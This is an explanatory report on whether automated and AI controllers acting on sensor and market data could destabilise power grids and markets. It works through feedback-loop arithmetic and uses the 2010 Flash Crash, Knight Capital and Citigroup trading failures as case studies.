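# Could AI controllers fed by sensor and market data destabilise critical infrastructure?

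## How a controller that reacts to data can become unstable

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure endangers life or stops essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and payments. Automatic controllers run much of it. Sensors send measurements, known as telemetry, to a controller, which compares them with a target and issues a command. The command changes how the equipment runs, which changes the next measurements. Engineers call this a feedback loop, in which a system's action changes the data that its next action depends on. Prices can also create a feedback loop. For example, a battery that sells power when the price is high helps push down the price it will respond to next.

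Most of these controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote by hand. A learned controller is one whose rule came out of data, or out of trial and error. The question is whether AI systems that run or learn inside such loops could amplify an error until a power grid, a plant or a transport system fails. The case for worry rests on four premises:

1. Controllers act on live data.
2. Their actions change that data, for themselves and for everyone else who reads it.
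3. Many of them act alike, and fast.
4. The protection that should stop them may be too slow or too weak.

Controllers act on live data, and their actions change that data, though AI's share of the work in electricity is still modest. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that outputs that are uneven or impossible to audit hold back wider use. AI is moving towards the control room. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Department of Energy funding for tools that would help manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

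The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that separate agents can act in unison when they have similar strategies and read the same or closely related signals. According to the survey, this correlated response is likely to get much worse if a few models underlie a vast number of seemingly different agents. Competition also speeds up agents' responses by favouring automated agents that act faster than the people overseeing them. Most of the disagreement is about the remaining issue, protection.

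The contrary argument starts from the fact that infrastructure needs feedback to work. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* gives the example of a car at 65 miles per hour that meets a one per cent slope. With a fixed throttle, the car loses 5 miles per hour, but a controller that reads the speedometer and adjusts the throttle cuts the loss by a factor of 101, to about 0.05 miles per hour. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a standard control textbook, lists this robustness as one of the two key properties of feedback, since corrective action can keep a system running properly even when the system itself changes.

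Infrastructure also has defences that operate independently of the controller. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page by the German economics ministry (BMWi), describes an arrangement dating from 2012 under which grid operators tendered each month for 3,000 MW of industrial demand that they could disconnect in an emergency, half within seconds and half within 15 minutes. On this view, an AI controller is one more imperfect component in a system designed with such components in mind, and a runaway instability would have to get past several layers of defence before anyone lost power.

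In *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country*, an announcement of 12 February 2026, Gartner predicts that this will happen by 2028. The prediction is very weak evidence on the question here. It comes from a single analyst firm, and the announcement offers no data, method or past incident, only a hypothetical example in which a forecasting model mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. The causes Gartner has in mind are a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal, and either could black out a region without a feedback loop.

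### Gain, delay and overshoot

The car example ignores time by assuming that the throttle acts instantly. According to the same textbook chapter, when timing matters, feedback can make the response worse than it would be without feedback, or make the whole system unstable. A household thermostat shows why.

Suppose it is 50°F outdoors and 55°F in a room, and at six in the morning the thermostat setting jumps to 65°F. The furnace turns on and heats the room until the temperature is slightly above the setting. The furnace then turns off, the room cools to slightly below the setting, and the furnace turns on again, so the temperature rises and falls around 65°F for the rest of the day.

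How far a system swings around its setting depends on gain and delay. Gain is how strongly the controller responds to an error of a given size. A furnace that burns at full power when the room is one degree too cold has a high gain, and one that burns very low has a low gain. Delay is the time between a change in the system and the response taking effect. Radiators add delay because they keep heating the room after the flame is out. A high-gain furnace with slow radiators will heat the room well past the setting. This is called overshoot, a correction larger than the error, which leaves an error in the opposite direction.

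Turning the flame down stops the overshoot but leaves the room cold for longer. Designers therefore want the highest gain that keeps the system stable. Turning a public-address amplifier up past that limit makes it squeal.

Feedback also passes on measurement errors. The textbook gives an example from one author's home, where new ovens were installed against the wall behind the thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the thermostat measures the warmth of the wall and the study gets very cold. The controller is working perfectly, but it regulates the temperature at the thermostat rather than in the study.

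### Six controllers settle, seven do not

The behaviour fits in one line of arithmetic. Let x be the error, for instance a shortage of power in megawatts, and let time run in equal steps:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Each step subtracts a correction from the current error. The correction is k times the error d steps earlier, where k is the total gain and d is the delay. With no delay and a gain of 1, the error disappears in one step. Still with no delay, a gain of 1.5 makes the first correction overshoot by half the original error and the second by a quarter in the other direction, and the overshoots keep shrinking toward zero. If the gain is above 2, each overshoot is bigger than the one before.

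Delay lowers that ceiling. The error dies away only if

0 < k < 2·sin(π / (2(2d+1)))

*Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) credits this result to Levin and May, who published it in a journal of population biology in 1976. *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives the same limit in terms of a cosine and extends it to pairs of linked quantities. The limit on k is 2 with no delay, 1 with one step of delay, about 0.62 with two steps and just under 0.15 with ten.

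Suppose a power station fails and leaves a grid 200 MW short. Identical controllers read the shortage with one step of delay, and each orders extra power equal to 15 per cent of the figure it read. None adjusts for the others' orders, so their gains add up. One controller has a gain of 0.15, six have a total gain of 0.9, and seven have 1.05. The table gives the shortage in megawatts, with a minus sign for a surplus.

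| Step | One controller | Six controllers | Seven controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 170 | 20 | −10 |
| 3 | 140 | −160 | −220 |
| 6 | 76 | 126 | 241 |
| 9 | 42 | −98 | −264 |
| 12 | 23 | 74 | 289 |

A single controller is slow and safe. Six controllers respond to a first reading of a 200 MW shortage by ordering 180 MW in total. Because of the delay, the next reading still shows 200 MW, so they order another 180 MW. The combined 360 MW turns the shortage into a surplus of 160 MW. This surplus is smaller than the original shortage, so the swings shrink. Seven controllers order 210 MW twice, which turns the same shortage into a surplus of 220 MW, and each later swing is larger than the one before.

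The boundary for one step of delay can be derived by assuming that the error is multiplied by the same number z at every step. Substituting this into the equation gives z² − z + k = 0. When k is above one quarter, the two solutions are complex numbers, so the error oscillates. Their product is k, so each has size √k, and the swings shrink when k is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. When k is below one quarter, the error doesn't oscillate, which is why the single controller's error falls gradually towards zero without overshooting.

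Delay in the readings destabilises the system as much as adding controllers does. With instant readings, thirteen of these controllers would be stable together. With two steps of delay, only four would be, and with ten steps, even one on its own would very slowly diverge.

The example assumes that every controller responds to the whole shortage. If a dispatcher gave each of seven controllers a seventh of it, the total gain would stay at 0.15. A system operator, the body that keeps electricity supply and demand equal from moment to moment, divides work among the reserves it commands in roughly this way. The danger comes from equipment that reads a common signal and acts on it independently.

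### Why testing one unit does not test the population

A laboratory that tested one of these controllers would correctly pass it. No amount of testing on that one unit would reveal what seven of them do on the same grid, because the fault arises from their combined effect.

Germany had a version of this problem with solar panels. The European grid runs at 50 Hz, and the frequency rises when generation exceeds demand. Until 2011, German solar installations had to shut down immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. That rule was sensible for a single installation, but by then there were so many that shutting them all down together would have turned a slight surplus into a large shortage. According to BMWi, a study by the consultancy Ecofys found that about 9 GW of solar power could disconnect at once on a sunny day, while the reserve for the whole interconnected European grid could cover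 about 3 GW.

*The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the engineering and certification company DNV, describes how the inverters (the devices that connect panels to the grid) might then have all reconnected at once when the frequency recovered, pushed it back over 50.2 Hz and shut down again. Engineers called this the yo-yo effect. DNV concludes that tests on individual inverters could not have exposed the problem, but tests of real devices wired to a simulated grid would have. *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, makes the general point that a single frequency threshold on a large number of units can endanger the entire interconnected system.

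This case involved no AI; the inverters followed a fixed rule. Studies revealed the hazard, and the government then ordered retrofits. The case shows that ordinary, well-meant engineering can produce a correlated response on a national scale. It also weakens the contrary argument, which relies on independent layers of defence, because the shared rule was itself a protection rule, and layers that all trip at the same threshold are not independent.

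New inverters, however, reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Clean Energy Wire reports that this behaviour has been mandatory across Europe since 2018 and has already helped steady the grid on some occasions. This supports the optimists, because a gentler response allowed the same kind of hardware that had threatened the grid's frequency to help stabilise it.

### Loops at three speeds

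AI can enter infrastructure through loops that run at very different speeds, and arguments about "feedback" often slide from one to another.

In the control loop, which runs in seconds to minutes, a sensor takes a measurement, a controller sends a command, and a valve or generator moves. The thermostat and the inverters are examples, and the one-line model describes this loop best. If the controller is a handwritten rule, an engineer can look up k and compare it with the limit. A neural network has no explicit k, and its response to a given error may vary with its other inputs, so the engineer has to measure its effective gain.

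In the market loop, many actors respond to one price. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a grid whose operator passes the wholesale price on to consumers without knowing how they will react. Consumers adjust their use, and the changed demand affects the next price. The equivalent of gain is the ratio between how strongly consumers respond to price and how strongly producers do. As this ratio rises, prices become more volatile, and once it exceeds one they may never settle. Batteries and smart appliances push the ratio towards one by making consumers more responsive.

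In Roozbehani and colleagues' model, the number of consumers also matters, because many identical consumers are mathematically equivalent to one very large consumer. The model is theoretical and makes simplifying assumptions, such as unlimited line capacity, and its consumers follow a fixed rule of self-interest. The researchers add that a well-designed controller placed between the wholesale market and the consumer could restore stability.

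*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, gives a hypothetical example of the same thing, in which language-model agents shop for energy or insurance. One seller cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it, the surge in demand raises the price, and the agents all switch to the next seller. Reid and colleagues think AI agents are new in that they could create loops of this speed and scale well outside high-frequency trading.

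The retraining loop is the slowest, at days to months. Developers retrain a model on data that its own earlier decisions influenced, so the decision rule itself changes. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists the drift of process models over time among the risks of AI in plants that provide essential services. Guarantees that hold for a single learning agent can also fail when several learn at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, reliably finds the best strategy under modest conditions when one agent uses it, but can keep cycling between strategies when several agents use it against each other.

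Retraining, the slow loop, can destabilise the fast one. If retraining makes each of the six controllers that settled a little more aggressive, raising its gain from 0.15 to 0.17, their total gain becomes 1.02 and the next shortage starts a swing that grows. This can happen even though each update is small and each updated controller would still pass a test by itself.

### Instability is not yet catastrophe

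An unstable loop may be harmless. A thermostat, for example, keeps switching the heating on and off without causing a problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly notes that cycles among learning agents are not necessarily risky in themselves, but can defeat the purpose of the system they occur in, such as an auction designed on the assumption that bids will converge on true values.

The arithmetic also exaggerates in one respect, because an unstable error in the equation grows forever. A real generator reaches full output and a real battery runs empty, so the swings stop growing at some size, which the rest of the system may or may not be able to absorb. How quickly they grow matters as much as how large they get. If nothing else intervened, the seven controllers would need more than a hundred steps to build their swings up to 3,000 MW, the figure BMWi gives for Europe's balancing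 reserve. That would take about seven minutes with four-second steps and more than a day with quarter-hour steps, which would give people ample time to respond. Fourteen controllers would reach 3,000 MW in eight steps.

An oscillation is therefore catastrophic only if it leads to physical or social damage. On a grid, the swings would have to affect the flow of power and not only prices. They would have to exceed what the reserves could offset, and either damage equipment or set off automatic disconnections that spread. The outage would then have to last long enough to hurt people who depend on the supply. The sequence can stop at any step, and most oscillations presumably end at the first or second. AI could also weaken safeguards directly, and the American and Australian guidance lists the bypassing of safety processes as a risk alongside drift.

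Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) make the fullest attempt to trace such a path for AI in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. In their scenario, trading agents in a highly automated electricity market read the same news and forecasts, imitate one another's purchases and drive up the price until an outside shock or profit-taking brings it down. They argue that such volatility would make ordinary planning and procurement of electricity unworkable and put security of supply at risk. They acknowledge that mature trading agents would not follow a trend blindly for ever, and that agents trained to bet against the trend would damp it. Because the scenario is constructed, it can show that the path is conceivable but not how likely it is. It gives the least support to the step from volatile prices to a physical shortage, which depends on how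 much equipment responds to the price and on what the system operator holds in reserve.

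## The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010

A market loop of this kind has gone out of control at full scale at least once, in shares rather than electricity. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the broad American stock market fell 5 to 6 per cent in four and a half minutes, then regained most of the loss within about 15 minutes. No news explained either movement. Because exchanges log every trade, researchers could analyse this failure in more detail than most.

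The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly released the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, on 30 September 2010. It places the start of the collapse in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000. The E-mini trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago, and share prices in New York tend to follow its price.

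Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, reproduce the core of the official narrative. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same main title, add the seller's name, the fund manager Waddell & Reed, and some of the stranger share prices. In Eastern time, the afternoon went like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | After a day of falling prices, Waddell & Reed starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
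| 2:41 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the morning's level. The exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stops falling |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consultancy Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:00 | Most individual shares have largely recovered |
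| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its price before the drop |

The one-cent trades resulted from placeholder quotes. Firms required to quote prices at all times often posted offers they never expected anyone to accept, such as to buy at a cent or to sell at $100,000. When the other buyers withdrew, orders to sell at any price were filled at these placeholder prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

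### How selling raised the permitted rate of selling

Waddell & Reed's program had one instruction about speed, which was to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". On a quiet day this is a sensible way to avoid swamping the market. But the volume the program measured included its own sales and every resale of the contracts it had sold.

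The loop fits in a line. Let V(t) be the volume in minute t, B the volume that would have occurred anyway, and h the number of trades that each contract from the program generates, counting the first sale. Then

V(t) = B + 0.09·h·V(t−1)

The gain here is 0.09h, where h is the number of times each contract changes hands. The gain is the share of any extra volume that comes back as new volume a minute later. If every buyer keeps what it buys, h is 1 and volume settles about 10 per cent above B. If each contract changes hands five times, volume settles 82 per cent above B. If each contract changes hands more than 11 times, the gain exceeds 1, and volume and sales both grow every minute until the order runs out.

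High-frequency traders pushed h up. These firms buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions, so a contract that one of them bought soon went to another. According to the joint report, they traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The program had no way to separate this trading from real demand, so it counted all of it. A volume of 27,000 contracts allowed the program to sell roughly 2,400 more in the following minute.

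In the working version of their study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) report that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. At the average volume of the previous three days, the 9 per cent rule would have spread the sale over about two hours and twenty minutes, but the sale took only about twenty minutes. According to the joint report, the same firm had earlier needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using methods that also took account of price and time.

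This loop does not account for the whole eightfold rise. For the equation alone to produce it, each contract would have had to change hands nearly ten times, and many other people were selling that afternoon for their own reasons. A seller who watches the price slows down when it drops. The rule removed that restraint and made selling speed up as the market became more frantic.

Meanwhile, buyers withdrew, and much of this was automatic too. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far too fast, so that a person could check whether the data was wrong. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, as switching off at 50.2 Hz was for each German solar inverter, but many firms stopped within the same few minutes, which left few buyers in the market.

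### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010) objected to the official account the day after its release, calling the sale a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and pointing out that it made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. More than half of the sale took place while prices were rising. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of all sales.

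CME Group had an interest in showing that its market worked properly, but its numbers fit the official ones. According to the joint report, the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which leaves 40,000 for the recovery. Even the figure of 5 per cent is compatible with a 9 per cent rule, because a program that bases its orders on the previous minute's volume falls behind when volume is accelerating. Some of its orders may also have gone unfilled, since about half had a minimum price, according to work cited by Kirilenko and colleagues.

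The objection is weak because it relies on gross sales. High-frequency firms sold huge numbers of contracts but bought nearly all of them back, so their sales raised total volume but added little to the pressure on the price. Kirilenko and colleagues measured that pressure more directly. While the price was falling, traders who were reducing their positions for the day sold 33,944 more contracts than traders who were building positions bought. Waddell & Reed's 35,000 contracts were about equal to that gap. This doesn't prove that the price would have held without Waddell & Reed's sales, since other sellers also contributed to the gap, but it makes "1.3 per cent of volume" a poor guide to the order's importance.

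Their study is the best source on who traded with whom. The researchers had confidential records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, across more than 15,000 accounts, showing the buyer, the seller, the time to the second and which side had accepted the other's price. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days and kept its net position near zero, both from minute to minute and at the end of those days. The researchers called the 16 busiest intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, "Market Makers". They based the groups on the three days before the crash, so behaviour during the crash couldn't affect the grouping.

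The intermediaries could not have absorbed a sell order of 75,000 contracts. High-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000, and market makers never more than 1,500. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders also aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further. Yet the statistical relationship between their holdings and the price was much the same during the fall as on the preceding days, while the relationship for market makers changed.

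The most useful finding for AI controllers may be that the fastest machines in the market behaved as they always had, so a test of their behaviour on 3, 4 or 5 May would have found nothing wrong. Even on ordinary days they tended to trade just before a price change. They made 34 per cent of all aggressive purchases, but 58 per cent of those among the last 100 contracts before the price ticked up. In a calm market this slightly speeds up a price change that was coming anyway, but during a crash it speeds up the fall.

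The study cannot establish how far that amounts to causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in the working version that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In the version that a journal accepted, they draw no causal inference from how holdings and prices moved together, because each affects the other. The data also omits unfilled orders, so it cannot show who decided against buying.

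In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, had helped create the conditions for the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about supply and demand. Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. On 6 May it changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders on the book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

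Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and faced about $38 million in penalties and repayments. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention and no further prison, citing "extraordinary cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). His guilty plea is good evidence that the manipulation happened but much weaker evidence of its effect, because no trial tested that claim. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steep fall began, and even the criminal complaint, in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, describes the imbalance that Sarao added to as one cause among several.

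Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders well away from the market price move that price, using data that Kirilenko's team lacked, the E-mini's visible order book to the millisecond. If such orders do move the price, imbalances among them should predict later price changes. They found little or no such relationship, and concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash. Their simulation of a large sale in an already nervous market did reproduce the crash, which supports the official account without excluding others. They concede that they could not rule out algorithms that searched for signals deep in the order book, because the firms' code is private.

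The best-supported explanation is therefore that a large sale in a thin market caused the crash, high-frequency trading amplified it, and Sarao contributed little, if anything. CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash.

These were rule-based algorithms. Waddell & Reed's program targeted a fixed percentage of trading volume, and Sarao's kept its orders a fixed distance from the market price. The high-frequency firms have never published their code, but nothing in the investigations suggests that their systems were learning during the event, and their steady behaviour suggests they were not. The crash is evidence that automatic systems can amplify one another to the point of collapse even when each works as its owner intended. Determining whether learning would make that better or worse requires evidence from trading systems that do learn.

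### Why five seconds were enough

A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a given level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and CME Group's exchange had a safeguard against these chains. Before executing one, the exchange's software checked whether it would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. If it would, the software stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction at a single price then restarted the market.

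For those five seconds V was zero. Selling couldn't raise volume, falling prices couldn't set off more stop orders, and high-frequency firms couldn't pass contracts to one another. The pause also made speed less important. A buyer who needs three seconds to notice a bargain is too late in continuous trading, where the market moves in milliseconds, but counts as much as the fastest machine in an auction.

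Waddell & Reed's program sold another 40,000 contracts after the pause, more than it had sold before, yet the price rose 6.4 per cent in 23 minutes. This is the best evidence that the price had fallen because there were too few buyers.

Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the pause alone caused the recovery. During the crash, reports of some trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the market with growing delays, so traders saw stale prices. Shortly after the pause, the lag reached 90 seconds, the point at which late reports began to be labelled "delayed". The recovery began at about the same time, and traders may have come back because they could trust their data again. The pause and the labelling were too close together for their effects to be separated, and Aldrich and colleagues allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. The pause also protected only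 the E-mini, and more than three minutes after it ended, Accenture shares traded at one cent.

### The limits that followed, and how they have done

The market-wide halt in force in 2010 required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow Jones index, so it never triggered. Regulators lowered the thresholds, and since 2013 a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 has stopped all American share trading for 15 minutes, while a fall of 20 per cent ends the day. The SEC also banned the placeholder quotes. For single stocks, exchanges first introduced five-minute halts and then a system called limit up–limit down, under which a share may not trade too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5 per cent. If the price stays pinned at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. (Limits on what a single firm may send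 to the market are a separate safeguard, and the collapse of Knight Capital shows why they matter.)

On 24 August 2015 the single-stock halts made things worse. The market opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China, and there were 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day, according to an SEC research note. Most of the trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. With some of the shares halted, traders could neither value the basket nor sell it, so they cut back this trading. The funds then fell much further than the shares they held, hit their own price limits, halted, reopened with few buyers and halted again. Nearly a fifth of exchange-traded products lost 20 per cent or more at some point that day, against about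 one in twenty ordinary shares. Exchanges later changed the reopening procedure so that a halt continues while buy and sell orders are badly out of balance.

Trading pauses worked less well in China in January 2016. New rules there paused the market after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The two thresholds were so close that the first pause gave investors a reason to sell before the market closed. On 7 January trading ended for the day within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rules after four days of use.

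In both failures, a safeguard changed the behaviour it was meant to contain. More often, a halt has little effect. American exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020 after 7 per cent falls, and prices kept falling until 23 March.

The latest test of trading halts came in South Korea. On 28 July 2026 its exchange first restricted program trading, a measure it calls a sidecar, and then stopped all trading for 20 minutes after the KOSPI share index fell 8 per cent (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The next day the index fell another 8 per cent and the exchange stopped trading again, for the eighth time that year (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). The two reports attribute the falls to oil prices, interest rates and doubts about spending on AI. The pause gave investors time to reconsider,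 but they still wanted to sell.

The sidecar is the more interesting tool here because it removes automatic participants and lets everyone else keep trading. EconoTimes' *Korea Exchange Pauses Program Buy Orders as KOSPI 200 Futures Rise 5%* describes one in October 2026 that blocked only program purchases for five minutes during a sharp rise. The sidecar on 28 July did not prevent the full halt.

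Investors and exchanges still blame algorithms for market turmoil. When Chinese technology shares swung violently in July 2026, many investors accused computer-driven funds. Huxiu's *跌停潮之后* ("After the wave of limit-down falls", 2026) argues that these funds did not start the decline and normally make it easier to trade. But in extreme conditions, it adds, their similar signals and risk limits made them sell together, which compressed weeks of adjustment into days. In India, Lai's *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (2026) reports that the head of the National Stock Exchange told traders to retrain their algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the closing auction. The exchange, like CME Group in 2010, had a reason to prefer that explanation.

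### A grid cannot stop for five seconds

After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled the worst trades, and most of the people involved ended up roughly where they had started. Operators of physical infrastructure have no real equivalent to this remedy, because they cannot undo a transformer burning out or a hospital losing power.

The other remedy was to pause trading. An electricity market can also be paused, and a system operator can then instruct power stations directly, but electricity keeps flowing in the meantime and supply still has to match demand. Suppose a grid with 2,000 MW of demand loses 200 MW of generation, and every controller freezes for five seconds. The missing energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down as they supply it. If they store the equivalent of five seconds of full output, which is typical, the pause uses up a tenth of that energy. Because the stored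 energy depends on the square of the speed, the generators slow by about 5 per cent, and the frequency drops from 50 Hz to about 47.4 Hz. European rules allow power stations to disconnect below 47.5 Hz.

Relays on real grids act sooner than that. In continental Europe, they start cutting off customers when the frequency falls to 49 Hz, which this grid would reach after two seconds. This is the closest thing a grid has to a trading halt, but it leaves those customers without power.

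## Runaway orders at Knight Capital and Citigroup

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders into the American stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Unlike the 2010 crash, in which many firms' programs amplified one another, this runaway came from a single firm. Knight was a New Jersey broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

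### An old program that had lost count

Knight's order router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Knight's programmers reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.

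Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the count reached the amount the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could still send child orders but could no longer detect when a parent order was complete.

From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag switched on Power Peg.

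The old code received 212 small customer orders and produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

A working router is a feedback loop. It subtracts the shares already traded from the customer's order, so the remainder shrinks with every trade until it reaches zero. Knight's router kept subtracting zero, so the remainder never shrank.

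The earlier grid example shows how this differs from an oscillation. The single cautious controller orders 15 per cent of the shortage it reads, so if its reading sticks at 200 MW, it orders 30 MW at every step. After seven steps the 200 MW shortage is gone, and after 20 steps the grid has a surplus of 400 MW. The error grows in a straight line instead of swinging back and forth, and a lower gain only slows the growth. A test of Power Peg on a single server would have exposed Knight's fault, whereas the seven controllers that destabilised the example grid had working feedback and showed a fault only when they ran together.

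### Warnings that nobody used

Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it had no link to the router. From 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

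Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Knight's final positions totalled $6.65 billion, so if they grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

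Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers as well, and the losses accelerated. Restoring the previous version is also a natural response to a bad update of an AI model, but it helps only if that version is still safe in the current system.

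### A $58 million sale entered as $444 billion

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order form had one field for the sale's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the form created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's two main financial regulators, describes what happened next.

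The trader did check the basket's value, but in a field that depended on an outside price feed, which was down. The software substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The soft block on the basket's total value also relied on the missing price, and showed only that the value could not be found. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click, then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the total as about $196 billion.

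| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Basket the trader created | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on the order form | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold only a small part of the basket, partly because its algorithm was spreading the orders over the whole day. Even so, a broad index of European shares fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

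Here the feedback worked. The algorithm tracked what it had sold and would have stopped once it had filled the order. But the order itself was wrong, as if someone had set a thermostat to 650°F instead of 65°F.

Citigroup's monitoring staff did not find the error. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about very large orders. As the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team raised the matter by e-mail 20 minutes after the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders.

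The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the regulator had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. It also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had never tested how an order flowed through all of them. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator, describes the case as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

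The same notice contains a closer parallel to Knight. In May 2021 a Citigroup system began sending orders for a single stock at about 600 a second, and it generated more than a million before staff stopped it. When Citigroup had switched off a duplicate check some months earlier, a software bug had also disabled the control against repeated orders. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff did not, because their notifications came from the disabled control.

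### Where the required limits would have cut in

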